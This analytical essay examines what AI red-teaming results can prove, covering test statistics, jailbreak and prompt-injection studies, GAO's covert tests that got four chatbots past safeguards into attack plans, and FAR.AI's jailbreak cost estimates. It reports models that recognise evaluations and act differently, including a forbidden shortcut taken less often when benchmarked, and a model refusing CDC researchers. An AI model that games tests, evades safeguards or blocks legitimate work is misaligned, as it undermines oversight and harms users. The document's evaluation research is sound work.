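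American officials in 2026 often seemed unmoved by favourable tests. They forced Claude Fable 5 offline despite having reviewed it themselves, and GPT-5.6 still had a restricted launch after a month of previews. Biden's order suggests that red teaming influenced what officials asked companies to do, but that is different from trusting a particular company's result.

There is even less evidence about buyers. TLDR AI and Android Central overstated what the tests had shown, but that doesn't show whether any customer bought a model because of their coverage. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey of staff at leading AI laboratories in which 98% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that laboratories should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. The survey measured support for red teaming, not how much anyone trusts the results.

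Researchers could fill the gap with a fairly simple experiment, showing business buyers the same AI product with no mention of red teaming, with a bare statement that experts had red-teamed it, or with that statement and a short list of the test's limits. If the bare statement made people more willing to buy and the list made them more cautious again, critics would have evidence of false assurance, and better reporting would seem a good remedy. If buyers ignored the list, reporting standards would probably achieve little, and it would matter more who runs the tests and who can stop a release.

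## What a clean test result can and cannot prove

Critics say that people read too much into red-team sign-offs. Statistics can help show how much a test with no failures proves. A few hundred clean trials are good evidence that a failure is uncommon, but almost no evidence about a failure that happens once in a million uses.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester sends the library's chatbot 300 random questions of the kind readers ask, and it never names a murderer. A chatbot that gave the murderer away once in every 100 questions would have a 99% chance of answering one question safely, but only a 0.99^300 chance, or about 5%, of answering all 300 safely. A failure rate of 1% or more would therefore rarely produce this clean result, and statisticians call 1% the "95% upper bound" on the rate.

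For *n* clean trials, the bound is the rate *p* at which

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *n* is about 30 or more, the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, meaning one result doesn't affect the chance of another, and that they all draw from the same pool of questions.

Doctors have used this "rule of three" for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that after *n* operations without a complication, the true risk could still be as high as 3/*n*. Drug-safety specialists apply the rule to side effects that no patient in a trial experienced, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For very rare failures, the number of trials needed soon becomes impractical. *How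 Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a program fails at most once in a billion runs would take roughly three billion clean runs.

The bound shows which failure rates the test makes unlikely, but it doesn't help much in choosing among the lower rates. We can see this by comparing the claim that the chatbot never fails with several rival claims. A chatbot that never fails is certain to pass, so a clean result favours that claim over a rival by a factor of 1 divided by the chance of passing if the rival were true.

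| Rival claim | Chance of 300 clean trials | Factor favouring "never fails" | Expected failures in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 1 time in 100 | 4.9% | About 20 | 1,000,000 |
| Fails 1 time in 1,000 | 74% | 1.35 | 100,000 |
| Fails 1 time in 10,000 | 97% | 1.03 | 10,000 |
| Fails 1 time in a million | 99.97% | 1.0003 | 100 |

If someone starts out undecided between "never fails" and "fails 1 time in 100", a clean test should raise their confidence in "never fails" from 50% to about 95%. If the alternative is "fails 1 time in a million", the same test should raise it only to about 50.01%. Yet at 100 million uses, a failure rate of 1 in a million would mean about 100 failures. A library could tolerate 100 spoilers, but 100 usable answers about making a biological weapon could be catastrophic.

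### The evidential ceiling

Developers seldom claim that a model never fails. They are more likely to say that it fails less often than some limit, or half as often as the previous model. Kaur, a researcher at APIsec Research Labs, worked out how far a clean result can support claims like these. The calculation compares an unsafe model, which gives a harmful answer to a share *p* of prompts, with an acceptable one, which does so at a fraction *r* of that rate. If a test of *n* prompts produces no harmful answers, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of

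[(1 − *rp*) / (1 − *p*)]^*n*

With *r* = 0, this is the calculation in the table above. With *r* = 0.5 and 520 prompts, as in the widely used AdvBench test, the factor is about 14 if the unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts, but only 1.3 if it fails on 0.1%.

Kaur defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that the model is safe, given a fixed testing budget. Evidence of safety and evidence of danger have separate ceilings. A result with no failures is the strongest evidence of safety a test can give, so the formula gives the safety ceiling when *n* is the largest number of prompts the budget allows. Rescoring or summarising the answers afterwards cannot raise that ceiling.

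This table, from Kaur's figures for *r* = 0.5, shows how many clean prompts are needed to raise the odds of an acceptable model by a given factor.

| Increase in the odds | Unsafe model fails 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

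How much a regulator should require the odds that a model is safe to rise depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, a regulator who starts undecided needs the odds to rise at least 100-fold. With Kaur's example budget of 100,000 prompts, a test that finds no failures cannot even double the odds if the unsafe model fails less than about once in 72,000 prompts.

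Nobody has good measurements of how often models give dangerous help with weapons, and Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is this rare. For dangers that are, Kaur recommends relying on other evidence instead of building ever larger tests. Stricter scoring might also help. If judges count borderline answers as failures, failures become more common. Airlines can similarly learn more from near misses than from crashes. The testers must then argue that borderline answers are a good guide to dangerous ones.

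### When a clean sheet outweighs a failure

People often assume that a single reproduced failure is stronger evidence than any number of clean answers. Kaur shows that this depends on how common the failure would be in an unsafe model. The two results carry equal weight when the unsafe model's failure rate is about

ln(1/*r*) / [2*n*(1 − *r*)]

For 520 prompts and *r* = 0.5, a clean result and a single failure are equally informative when the unsafe model's failure rate is 1 in 750. The clean result is more informative if that rate is higher, and less informative if it is lower. At 1 in 100,000, a single failure provides about 266 times as much evidence as a clean result, measured in bits (the logarithm of the factor by which the odds change).

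The claim that a clean result can outweigh a failure is less surprising than it sounds. In Kaur's main example, an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable model fails at half that rate. Over 520 prompts, the unsafe model should produce about five failures and the acceptable one between two and three. A single failure is therefore evidence for the acceptable model, and a clean result is stronger evidence for it. The two results favour different models, with the clean result still the stronger evidence, only if the unsafe model's failure rate is between 1 in 750 and about 1 in 375.

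A reproduced failure also proves that the model can produce the harmful answer, which matters if one such answer is enough to do serious damage. A clean test result is almost no evidence that the model can't produce it, because a model that gives the answer once in a million tries will nearly always pass.

### Eight test suites

Kaur also examined eight widely used sets of test prompts to see what claims they were large enough to support. Suppose an old model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and a new one to 0.5%. The largest set, SafetyBench, with 2,100 questions, had a 59.3% chance of detecting the improvement. AdvBench had a 22.6% chance, and HarmBench, with 400 prompts, had an 18.7% chance. An 80% chance, a common standard in research, would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

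The suites are better at the easier task of detecting a model that fails too often. Seven of the eight have less than a 5% chance of finding no failures in a model that fails on 1% of prompts. But AdvBench would find no failures 59.4% of the time in a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts, and none of the suites has the 2,995 prompts needed to reduce that chance below 5%.

These figures compare the suites' sizes, not their quality. Kaur assumed the failure rates, and two of the suites measure something else. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench asks multiple-choice questions about safety.

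Even a large suite may provide less evidence than its size suggests, because authors often write many prompts from one template. If a model refuses one of them, it will probably refuse the rest. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* measures how closely their results agree. If AdvBench had 25 prompts per template and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, its 520 prompts would provide only as much evidence as about 153 independent ones.

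Test prompts may also differ from those people send in practice. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench were more than three times as similar to each other as to real users' questions. But those questions came from ordinary conversations, and the test prompts may be closer to what attackers send.

Readers can't make these calculations unless a developer publishes the number of trials. In nine reports from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful answers and trials. In September 2026, two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra did not give the number of questions in its internal test for made-up answers.

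### Seeing further with the same prompts

A pass or fail result doesn't show how likely a prompt is to work, and a prompt that the model refused today might work on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, even when that probability was tiny. They fitted a trend to the ten most dangerous prompts in a small test and used it to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set was to produce a harmful answer.

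Researchers used the results of 900 prompts to predict those of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A clean result on 900 prompts would reveal much less on its own. But in their tests of the worst prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. It also assumes that later prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers won't adjust to the model's answers.

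### Why attackers break the assumptions

Real attackers use each answer to choose their next prompt, so their attempts are neither independent nor a random sample of what users ask.

A failure rate is an average over a collection of prompts. A chatbot that fails on one question in a million may fail every time someone asks that question. An attacker who finds the question can use it repeatedly, and if the attacker posts it online, so can anyone who copies it. So 300 clean answers to randomly chosen questions are weak evidence that the chatbot will withstand a determined attacker, even if the 3/*n* bound is correct for ordinary users.

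Kaur's solution is to count a whole attack campaign as one trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each to the answers so far, has run one trial, and a second would need a fresh start by someone who hasn't seen the first expert's work. If such campaigns succeed against a share *q*₁ of unsafe models and *q*₀ of acceptable ones, a failed campaign raises the odds that the model is acceptable by a factor of

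(1 − *q*₀) / (1 − *q*₁)

Suppose that a red team can break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. Getting the same evidence from a fixed list would take about 4,400 prompts without an unsafe response, if an unsafe model gave one on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable model on 0.05%. If the team could also break 85% of acceptable models, its failure would raise the odds only 1.5 times, even though it would be just as good at breaking unsafe ones. These numbers are illustrative, because hardly anyone has measured the real ones. To estimate how often a team breaks unsafe models, a developer could give it a model known to be unsafe and see how often it succeeds.

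The calculation suggests that good red teams are worth paying for even though they make few independent trials. But it also means that a report of a failed attack needs to include who attacked and how often they usually succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that tests can fail to break a defence but cannot prove that it is robust. If skilled teams can break nearly every model, their success does little to show which model is safer, and the cost of an attack may be a better measure.

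### Attack success rates that cannot be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, a January 2026 paper by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, sets out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Both rates must describe the same kind of success, and the tests must measure it accurately. The paper draws an analogy with medicine, where it would make no sense to judge a new drug by how many patients survived two years and an old one by how many survived three.

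Researchers found an uneven comparison in a well-known paper on jailbreaks, which reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. For each harmful request, the new method was given 392 answers and counted as successful if the best one passed, while the older method was given only one. Even a method that works on only 1% of tries would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but the two percentages can't show that it is. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of tries.

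Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repetition would work without any jailbreak. They sent 160 requests from another study to a small version of Meta's Llama 2 model, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the other study had scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries, and most had scored below 60%. The figures are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different judges, but a jailbreak that succeeds no more often than repetition adds little.

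Judges can also distort a comparison by making different mistakes on different models. Suppose two models each give 50 harmful answers out of 100, and a judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly.

| | Harmful answers the judge catches | Harmless answers it wrongly flags | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 38 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 46% |
| Second model | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60% |

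The second model appears less safe, although both are equally unsafe and the judge is equally accurate on each. To catch this, testers would need to check the judge's errors separately for each model and attack method.

Some test requests aren't harmful. In the study of 17 jailbreaks, one "harmful" request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the study's ten political requests. Yet the study had reported success rates above 80% in that category as a weakness of OpenAI's models. A model could improve its score on such a test by refusing more harmless questions.

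### Thousands of attacks that may be one attack

A large number of successful attacks can mislead, much as a large number of clean answers can, because AI red teams may be finding one attack again and again. The security news site Help Net Security reported this possibility on November 20, 2026, in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), which describes an experiment from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user, such as a web page or an email, and the agent obeys them. Developers often use automated tools to find such attacks, then retrain the agent to resist them.

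In one study, He and colleagues tested whether a tool that finds more attacks also produces a safer agent. They ran two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against two small open-weight models on 560 practice tasks. Against one of the models, Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained each model on each collection in two ways, one of which rewarded the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. They tried three new kinds of attack on the retrained agents, using 40 tasks from a different test, and recorded the worst result for each agent.

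| Model and retraining method | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 47.5% (19 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Qwen3-4B, copying good examples | 12.5% (5 of 40) | 15.0% (6 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 25.0% (10 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying good examples | 20.0% (8 of 40) | 15.0% (6 of 40) |

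PISmith's collection led to a weaker defence in three of the four settings, but two of those three differences are only one or two tasks. On Llama the tools had collected nearly the same number of attacks (1,783 and 1,671), so those results are little help in judging the effect of a bigger collection. The only large difference, in the first row, falls just short of statistical significance in a standard test that treats the two agents' results as separate samples. Zorz adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the percentages don't describe everyday use. The experiment is good evidence that collecting more attacks doesn't always improve a defence, but not that it usually weakens one.

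To find out why, He and colleagues used a language model to sort the attacks by technique. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the techniques found so far accounted for a set of new attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score stopped rising at around 0.20, and PISmith's stalled or fell after the first two of nine rounds. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to changes in wording, so a tool can satisfy them by rephrasing an attack that already works. PIPETTE, the researchers' own tool, earns an extra reward for new techniques and reached about 0.60. The comparison somewhat favours PIPETTE, because the researchers designed it around the same kind of score.

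*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports a similar narrowing. Over 12 rounds, three runs of an automated attacker lost 37% to 39% of the variety in their attacks while their success rate rose. The loss was smaller after the researchers adjusted for attack length, and the runs' stopping point depended on the results, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

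Duplicate attacks also make a clean result weaker evidence. Suppose a developer retrains an agent and reports that it now resists all 7,132 attacks. Treating each attack as an independent trial would give a bound of 3/7,132, or about 0.04%. If the attacks were variations on 30 techniques, the number of independent trials would be closer to 30 and the bound closer to 10%. Neither bound would cover a technique that the tool never found.

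### Models that recognise tests

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers did better than its predecessors. The researchers measured only whether models could recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or behave differently as a result.

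Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Anthropic examined a model's internal activity. Anthropic found signs that the model recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a popular programming test and 16% from a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

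There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The post describes this work as very tentative, and telling a model about a test is different from letting it work that out. Anthropic's own audit of the related Claude Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for not saying whether this made the model look better or worse.

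Recognizing a test can make a model behave better or worse than it would in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moving them in opposite directions. If this holds more widely, readers cannot correct for test recognition by assuming that every model is somewhat worse than its score.

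Running more trials doesn't correct for a model behaving differently when it is tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a model that schemes in 5% of tests, against a safety limit of 10%. If being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model schemes 25% of the time in real use, and running the test a million times would only measure the 5% more precisely. The 20 points are hypothetical, but someone would have to estimate the real figure before using the test to claim that the model is within the limit.

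This problem is probably most serious for behaviour that a model can hide, such as deliberately doing badly on a test. It may matter less for jailbreaks, because a red team's request can look much like a criminal's, which gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

### What a red-team report can claim

Different results support different claims, and a careful report would keep to the ones its tests can bear.

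| What the testers found | What the report can say | What it should not say |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful answer that they could reproduce | This version can give this answer under these conditions | How often customers will see it |
| No failures in *n* independent prompts | With 95% confidence, the failure rate on prompts like these is below about 3/*n* | That the model is safe, or that rarer failures don't exist |
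| No universal jailbreak after several attack campaigns | These teams found none with this much time and access, and they usually break an unsafe model this often | That no universal jailbreak exists |
| A lower attack success rate than another model | This model failed less often with the same requests, number of tries and scoring rules, after checks for judge errors | That it is safer against every attack |
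| Thousands of successful attacks, since blocked | How many distinct techniques the attacks used, and how the model did against new ones | That the number of attacks shows how thorough the search was |
| Good behaviour that a model might fake | How the model behaved in the test, and any evidence about real use | That it behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test |

For the library's chatbot, a good statement might read: "Testers sent version 3 of the chatbot 300 questions, chosen at random from readers' past questions. It named no murderers. With 95% confidence, it would name one in response to fewer than 1% of such questions. The test did not cover readers who try to trick the chatbot." Most people could understand this, and it is short enough to use in place of "extensively red-teamed".

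Developers sometimes acknowledge the limits of clean results. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to consider the results alongside the remaining failures, the model's awareness of tests and the limits of monitoring. The warning would be more useful with numbers, such as the upper bound for each kind of harm.

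Kaur wants developers to decide before running a test what counts as a failure and how small a difference the test must be able to detect, so that they can't choose the most flattering claim afterwards. If a harm is too rare for any affordable test to detect reliably, Kaur wants developers to state in the report that a clean result cannot certify safety and to name the other evidence they are relying on.

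## How tested safeguards have held up after release

The simplest way to check a red team's result is to have someone else attack the product after its release. Two organisations did roughly this in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Investigators working for the US Congress got plans for terrorist attacks from each of the four most popular chatbots. The safety research organisation FAR.AI attacked four leading models and found no universal jailbreak for two of them.

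### Four covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, normally reviews government work, but it tested commercial AI products because Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked how people could misuse AI already on the market. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the tests, which GAO ran in the spring without telling the companies and made public on November 18.

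GAO chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok based on usage statistics. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), ran each test only once.

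All four platforms suggested a method of attack and a specific target in a major American city. The two given the bomb scenario also gave an exact date and time. One of the others suggested a season, and the last gave no timing. Each plan took less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted in every test, for example by refusing or suspending an account, but GAO got past them with what it calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques".

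GAO used "viable" to mean that the information was sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. It checked this through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of computer security, said the experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). But *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan put roads in the wrong place, and that at another site the investigators found obstacles that would have made the attack harder.

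The experts judged whether the information was good enough, but not whether an amateur could have acted on it. ABC News reports that, according to Anthropic, users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with help from the company's model. They may have failed because of the safeguards or because missiles are hard to build.

GAO withheld its prompts and the technical details of the plans. It also redacted information about the models and labelled the platforms A to D, so readers cannot tell which one produced which plan. It shared findings with companies that asked. This secrecy is easy to defend for bomb-making instructions, but it means outsiders cannot check how bad the answers were. Anthropic told GAO that it could not verify the findings either.

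### Three hundred prompts and one plan

One of the companies discussed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. Its representatives said a third had produced harmless answers, a third refusals, and a third attempts to steer the user towards something less harmful, FedScoop reports. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" Walsh said, but he added that his investigators had still got what they were after.

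By the company's count, the attack success rate per prompt was close to zero, yet GAO says it got a workable plan from every platform. A few harmful answers might have been enough, since five out of 300 would be less than 2%. Or the investigators may have put the plans together from answers that each looked harmless. The second explanation fits GAO's remark that the information "wasn't new" and that the platforms' contribution was to combine it. If it is right, a classifier that reads one question and answer at a time would have trouble stopping such a plan, and a red team that scores single answers could miss the problem too.

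### What the four tests leave open

It is hard to say which sign-off, if any, the GAO tests contradict. Google said that the investigators had used earlier models, and all four companies said they had improved their products since. According to ABC News, the tests began in April, so they probably did not cover Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, which both came out in June. Much of the testing that developers publish concerns biological weapons and hacking, and Fable 5's classifiers at launch covered hacking, biology and chemistry. Plans for a homemade bomb or a physical attack on a substation may fall partly outside these categories. If a company had never tested for such plans, GAO found a gap in what its tests covered, not a test that gave the wrong result.

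Anthropic also disputed the comparison between the models. The objection is reasonable, because each platform was tested only once, on a single scenario. Platform A did worst, but that could be because its safeguards were weaker or because the bomb scenario was easier.

Still, the investigators succeeded with all four platforms, so a skilled person who spends up to 12 hours on one of these chatbots probably gets through about half the time or more. If the usual success rate were below about 47%, the chance of succeeding with all four would have been under 5% (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05), assuming the platforms are about equally hard to break.

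More importantly, GAO had nothing to compare the chatbots with. It states that the platforms produced their plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months", but all four of its tests used a chatbot, so they did not measure how long the same investigator would have needed with an ordinary search engine. The chatbots removed a serious obstacle if that would have taken ten weeks, but if it would have taken two days, they saved only a little time and better safeguards would hardly slow a terrorist down.

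A chatbot can explain a step that the user doesn't understand, while a search engine mostly finds pages that the user must understand without help. Beginners may therefore gain much more from a chatbot than GAO's investigators did, though they may also be worse at getting past the safeguards. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The tests are good evidence that the safeguards failed, but they don't reliably measure how much danger the failure added.

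In an earlier investigation with many more trials, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers planning violence in hundreds of tests in November and December 2025. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) reports that eight of the ten popular chatbots tested gave usable help. The other two did not, so the failure was not inevitable. The testers used the default free versions, which are closer to what most people have than the prototypes that government institutes receive.

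### The reaction in Congress

Hassan is due to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027, and Mascaro reports that one of her first hearings will be about the risks of AI. Hassan said that a terrorist could now get "a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack in less than 12 hours. Her claim goes somewhat further than GAO's, since the people who needed less than 12 hours were professional investigators.

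She also said that the threat was "no longer theoretical". Real cases support that better than GAO's simulated ones do. According to ABC News, authorities say that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. But these cases have the same problem as GAO's tests, because the gunmen might have planned the shootings without it.

OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond to the findings and acknowledged "the work that remains". SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it worked on safety with each new model. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. It said it assumes any single safeguard can fail, so it layers them to make misuse less likely.

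That defence is reasonable, but it makes the safeguards hard to judge by a single breach. A company that expects some attackers to succeed should be able to say how many, or at least how much effort they will need.

### What a reliable jailbreak costs

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which FAR.AI published on July 29, 2026, estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models. To count, an attack must succeed on three quarters of the requests in a subject.

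| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for an attack that worked in every subject tested, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably more than $14,000 |

To get these figures, FAR.AI divided jailbreaks into building blocks and built a toolkit that recombines them automatically. It then sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models and calculated how much someone with the same toolkit would pay to find an attack that met FAR.AI's standard. Some of the blocks came from public forums and code repositories, where FAR.AI says a person could find them in about 15 minutes.

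The simplest such estimate uses two numbers, the share *s* of the toolkit's attacks that are universal and the cost *c* of trying one attack. An attacker will need 1/*s* tries on average to find a universal one, and will spend about *c*/*s*. If one attack in 16 were universal and each try cost $4, an attacker would expect to spend about $64.

When no attack works, *s* is unknown and the calculation changes. By the 3/*n* rule, 1,500 failures in a row would suggest that fewer than 1 attack in 500 is universal, so finding one would cost at least about 500*c*. This minimum holds only for attacks that the same toolkit could produce. FAR.AI itself writes that its $14,000 figure is not a certificate of safety.

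The price is for an attacker who already has the toolkit, which took specialists to build. It also reflects only the difficulty of finding an attack, not the consequences if the developer notices the search and closes the account. Both omissions make an attack look cheaper than it would be for most people.

Other omissions work in the opposite direction. FAR.AI deliberately withheld some attacks, and its headline prices assume a low-effort attacker. An expert can find far more universal jailbreaks, as FAR.AI's own red-teamer did. The automated judge also missed some successful answers in the sample that staff checked, so a few of the attacks it rejected may have met the standard.

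Under FAR.AI's three-quarters rule, an attack that got dangerous answers to 60% of the requests about explosives would not count as universal, and if no other attack did better, the model would appear unbroken. But an attacker who needs only one plan would be satisfied with a much lower success rate. This may partly explain why GAO succeeded with every platform while FAR.AI failed with two models, though the newer models may also have been better protected.

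Even an accurate price would need some interpretation. A beginner with a grudge probably won't spend $14,000, but an organised gang or a government could pay that once and reuse the attack until the developer blocked it. A high price for one model also doesn't help much if the attacker can switch to another. For any task that Grok 4.5 can do as well as Claude Fable 5, the relevant price in July was $58.

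FAR.AI published a minimum standard alongside the ranking, listing the attacks that a leading model should withstand. It includes only attacks that other developers' existing defences already stop. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI. This seems a better use of the tests than treating the dollar figures as exact, because a model that can be broken with publicly known techniques has clearly failed, even though resisting them is only the easier part of the test.

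The July prices are also becoming outdated, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since. FAR.AI has promised to update the leaderboard as new models come out.

The Next Web reports that Cisco, which sells network and security products, tested a larger group of 15 models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Cisco's researchers tried to get information about biological weapons, and they got past the guardrails on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. Like FAR.AI, they found very large differences between models, with success rates ranging from 8% to 88%. But a success rate counts each breach separately, so a model could do badly in Cisco's test and still have no universal jailbreak.

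### Whether safeguards are getting harder to break

A ranking from a single month can't show a trend. The closest evidence of a trend comes from Davies, of the British institute AISI, who reported in 2025 a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

AISI's 2026 figures look less encouraging at first. Its testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours and often needed only hours for GPT-5.6. More than two days of work on Claude Fable 5 produced only a partial one. Only Fable 5 looks clearly harder to break than the best model of 2025.

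These figures don't form a consistent series, however. The GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 figures concern hacking, where safeguards have to let through a lot of legitimate work that resembles an attack. AISI's inside access varied between exercises, and so did the result it timed, since a jailbreak for one question achieves much less than a universal one. The attackers were also improving. AISI developed a new method of attack in February 2026, so a safeguard that took seven hours to break after that date would be stronger than one that took seven hours before it.

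GPT-5.6 is the most puzzling case, because AISI broke it repeatedly before its release and FAR.AI could not break it afterwards. OpenAI tried to block each jailbreak that AISI reported, and those fixes may also have stopped FAR.AI's attacks. But FAR.AI's toolkit combined known techniques in bulk, while AISI's specialists could study the safeguards and change their approach. *The Attacker Moves Second* found in 2025 that adaptive attacks, which are changed in response to the defence, defeated most of the published defences it examined, although many had looked strong in their designers' own tests. A team like AISI's might therefore still find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 fairly cheaply. If three specialists at $150 an hour each needed eight hours, their labour would cost $3,600, about a quarter of FAR.AI's minimum.

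Set beside each other, the results before and after release look like this.

| Product | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak, but AISI had a partial one | Amazon found a narrow jailbreak within days, and FAR.AI found no universal one in July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round | FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in July |
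| ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 | Unknown, because GAO did not disclose the versions | GAO got an attack plan from each |

Testing before release predicted fairly well how Fable 5's safeguards would hold up. Testers found partial failures but no universal jailbreak, and so did the people who attacked it later, including those at Amazon whose report led to its suspension. For GPT-5.6, the public record contains a bad result before release and a better one after it, the opposite of what critics of sign-offs would predict. Two models are far too few to generalise from, and different people attacked them before and after release.

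### Two readings of the same failures

GAO found that common techniques could get four of the most widely used chatbots to help plan an attack, even after years of testing. People who believe that red teaming gives false assurance can cite this finding, since a customer who had read that these products were "extensively red-teamed" would probably have expected stronger safeguards.

But GAO's results would be stronger evidence of false assurance if they contradicted a developer's specific claim, and developers often say that their safeguards can fail. Without knowing the model versions, nobody can look up what the testers found before release, which subjects they covered or what remained unfixed. Some company's testers may have found exactly this weakness and reported it accurately.

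The opposing view is that attacks are becoming harder to carry out because developers keep red-teaming their models and fixing what they find. FAR.AI credits the strongest safeguards in its tests to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. It also notes that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence. If two companies have closed these gaps and two have not, the gaps probably remain for lack of effort, and finding them is useful.

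This argument also has a weakness. The companies with the strongest safeguards run more tests, but they probably also spend more on classifiers and monitoring, and they may accept more false positives. A model that refused every question about biology would be very expensive to jailbreak but useless to biologists. The Next Web reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Some of what makes Claude expensive to jailbreak may therefore also obstruct legitimate users, and neither FAR.AI's figures in dollars nor AISI's in hours measure that harm.

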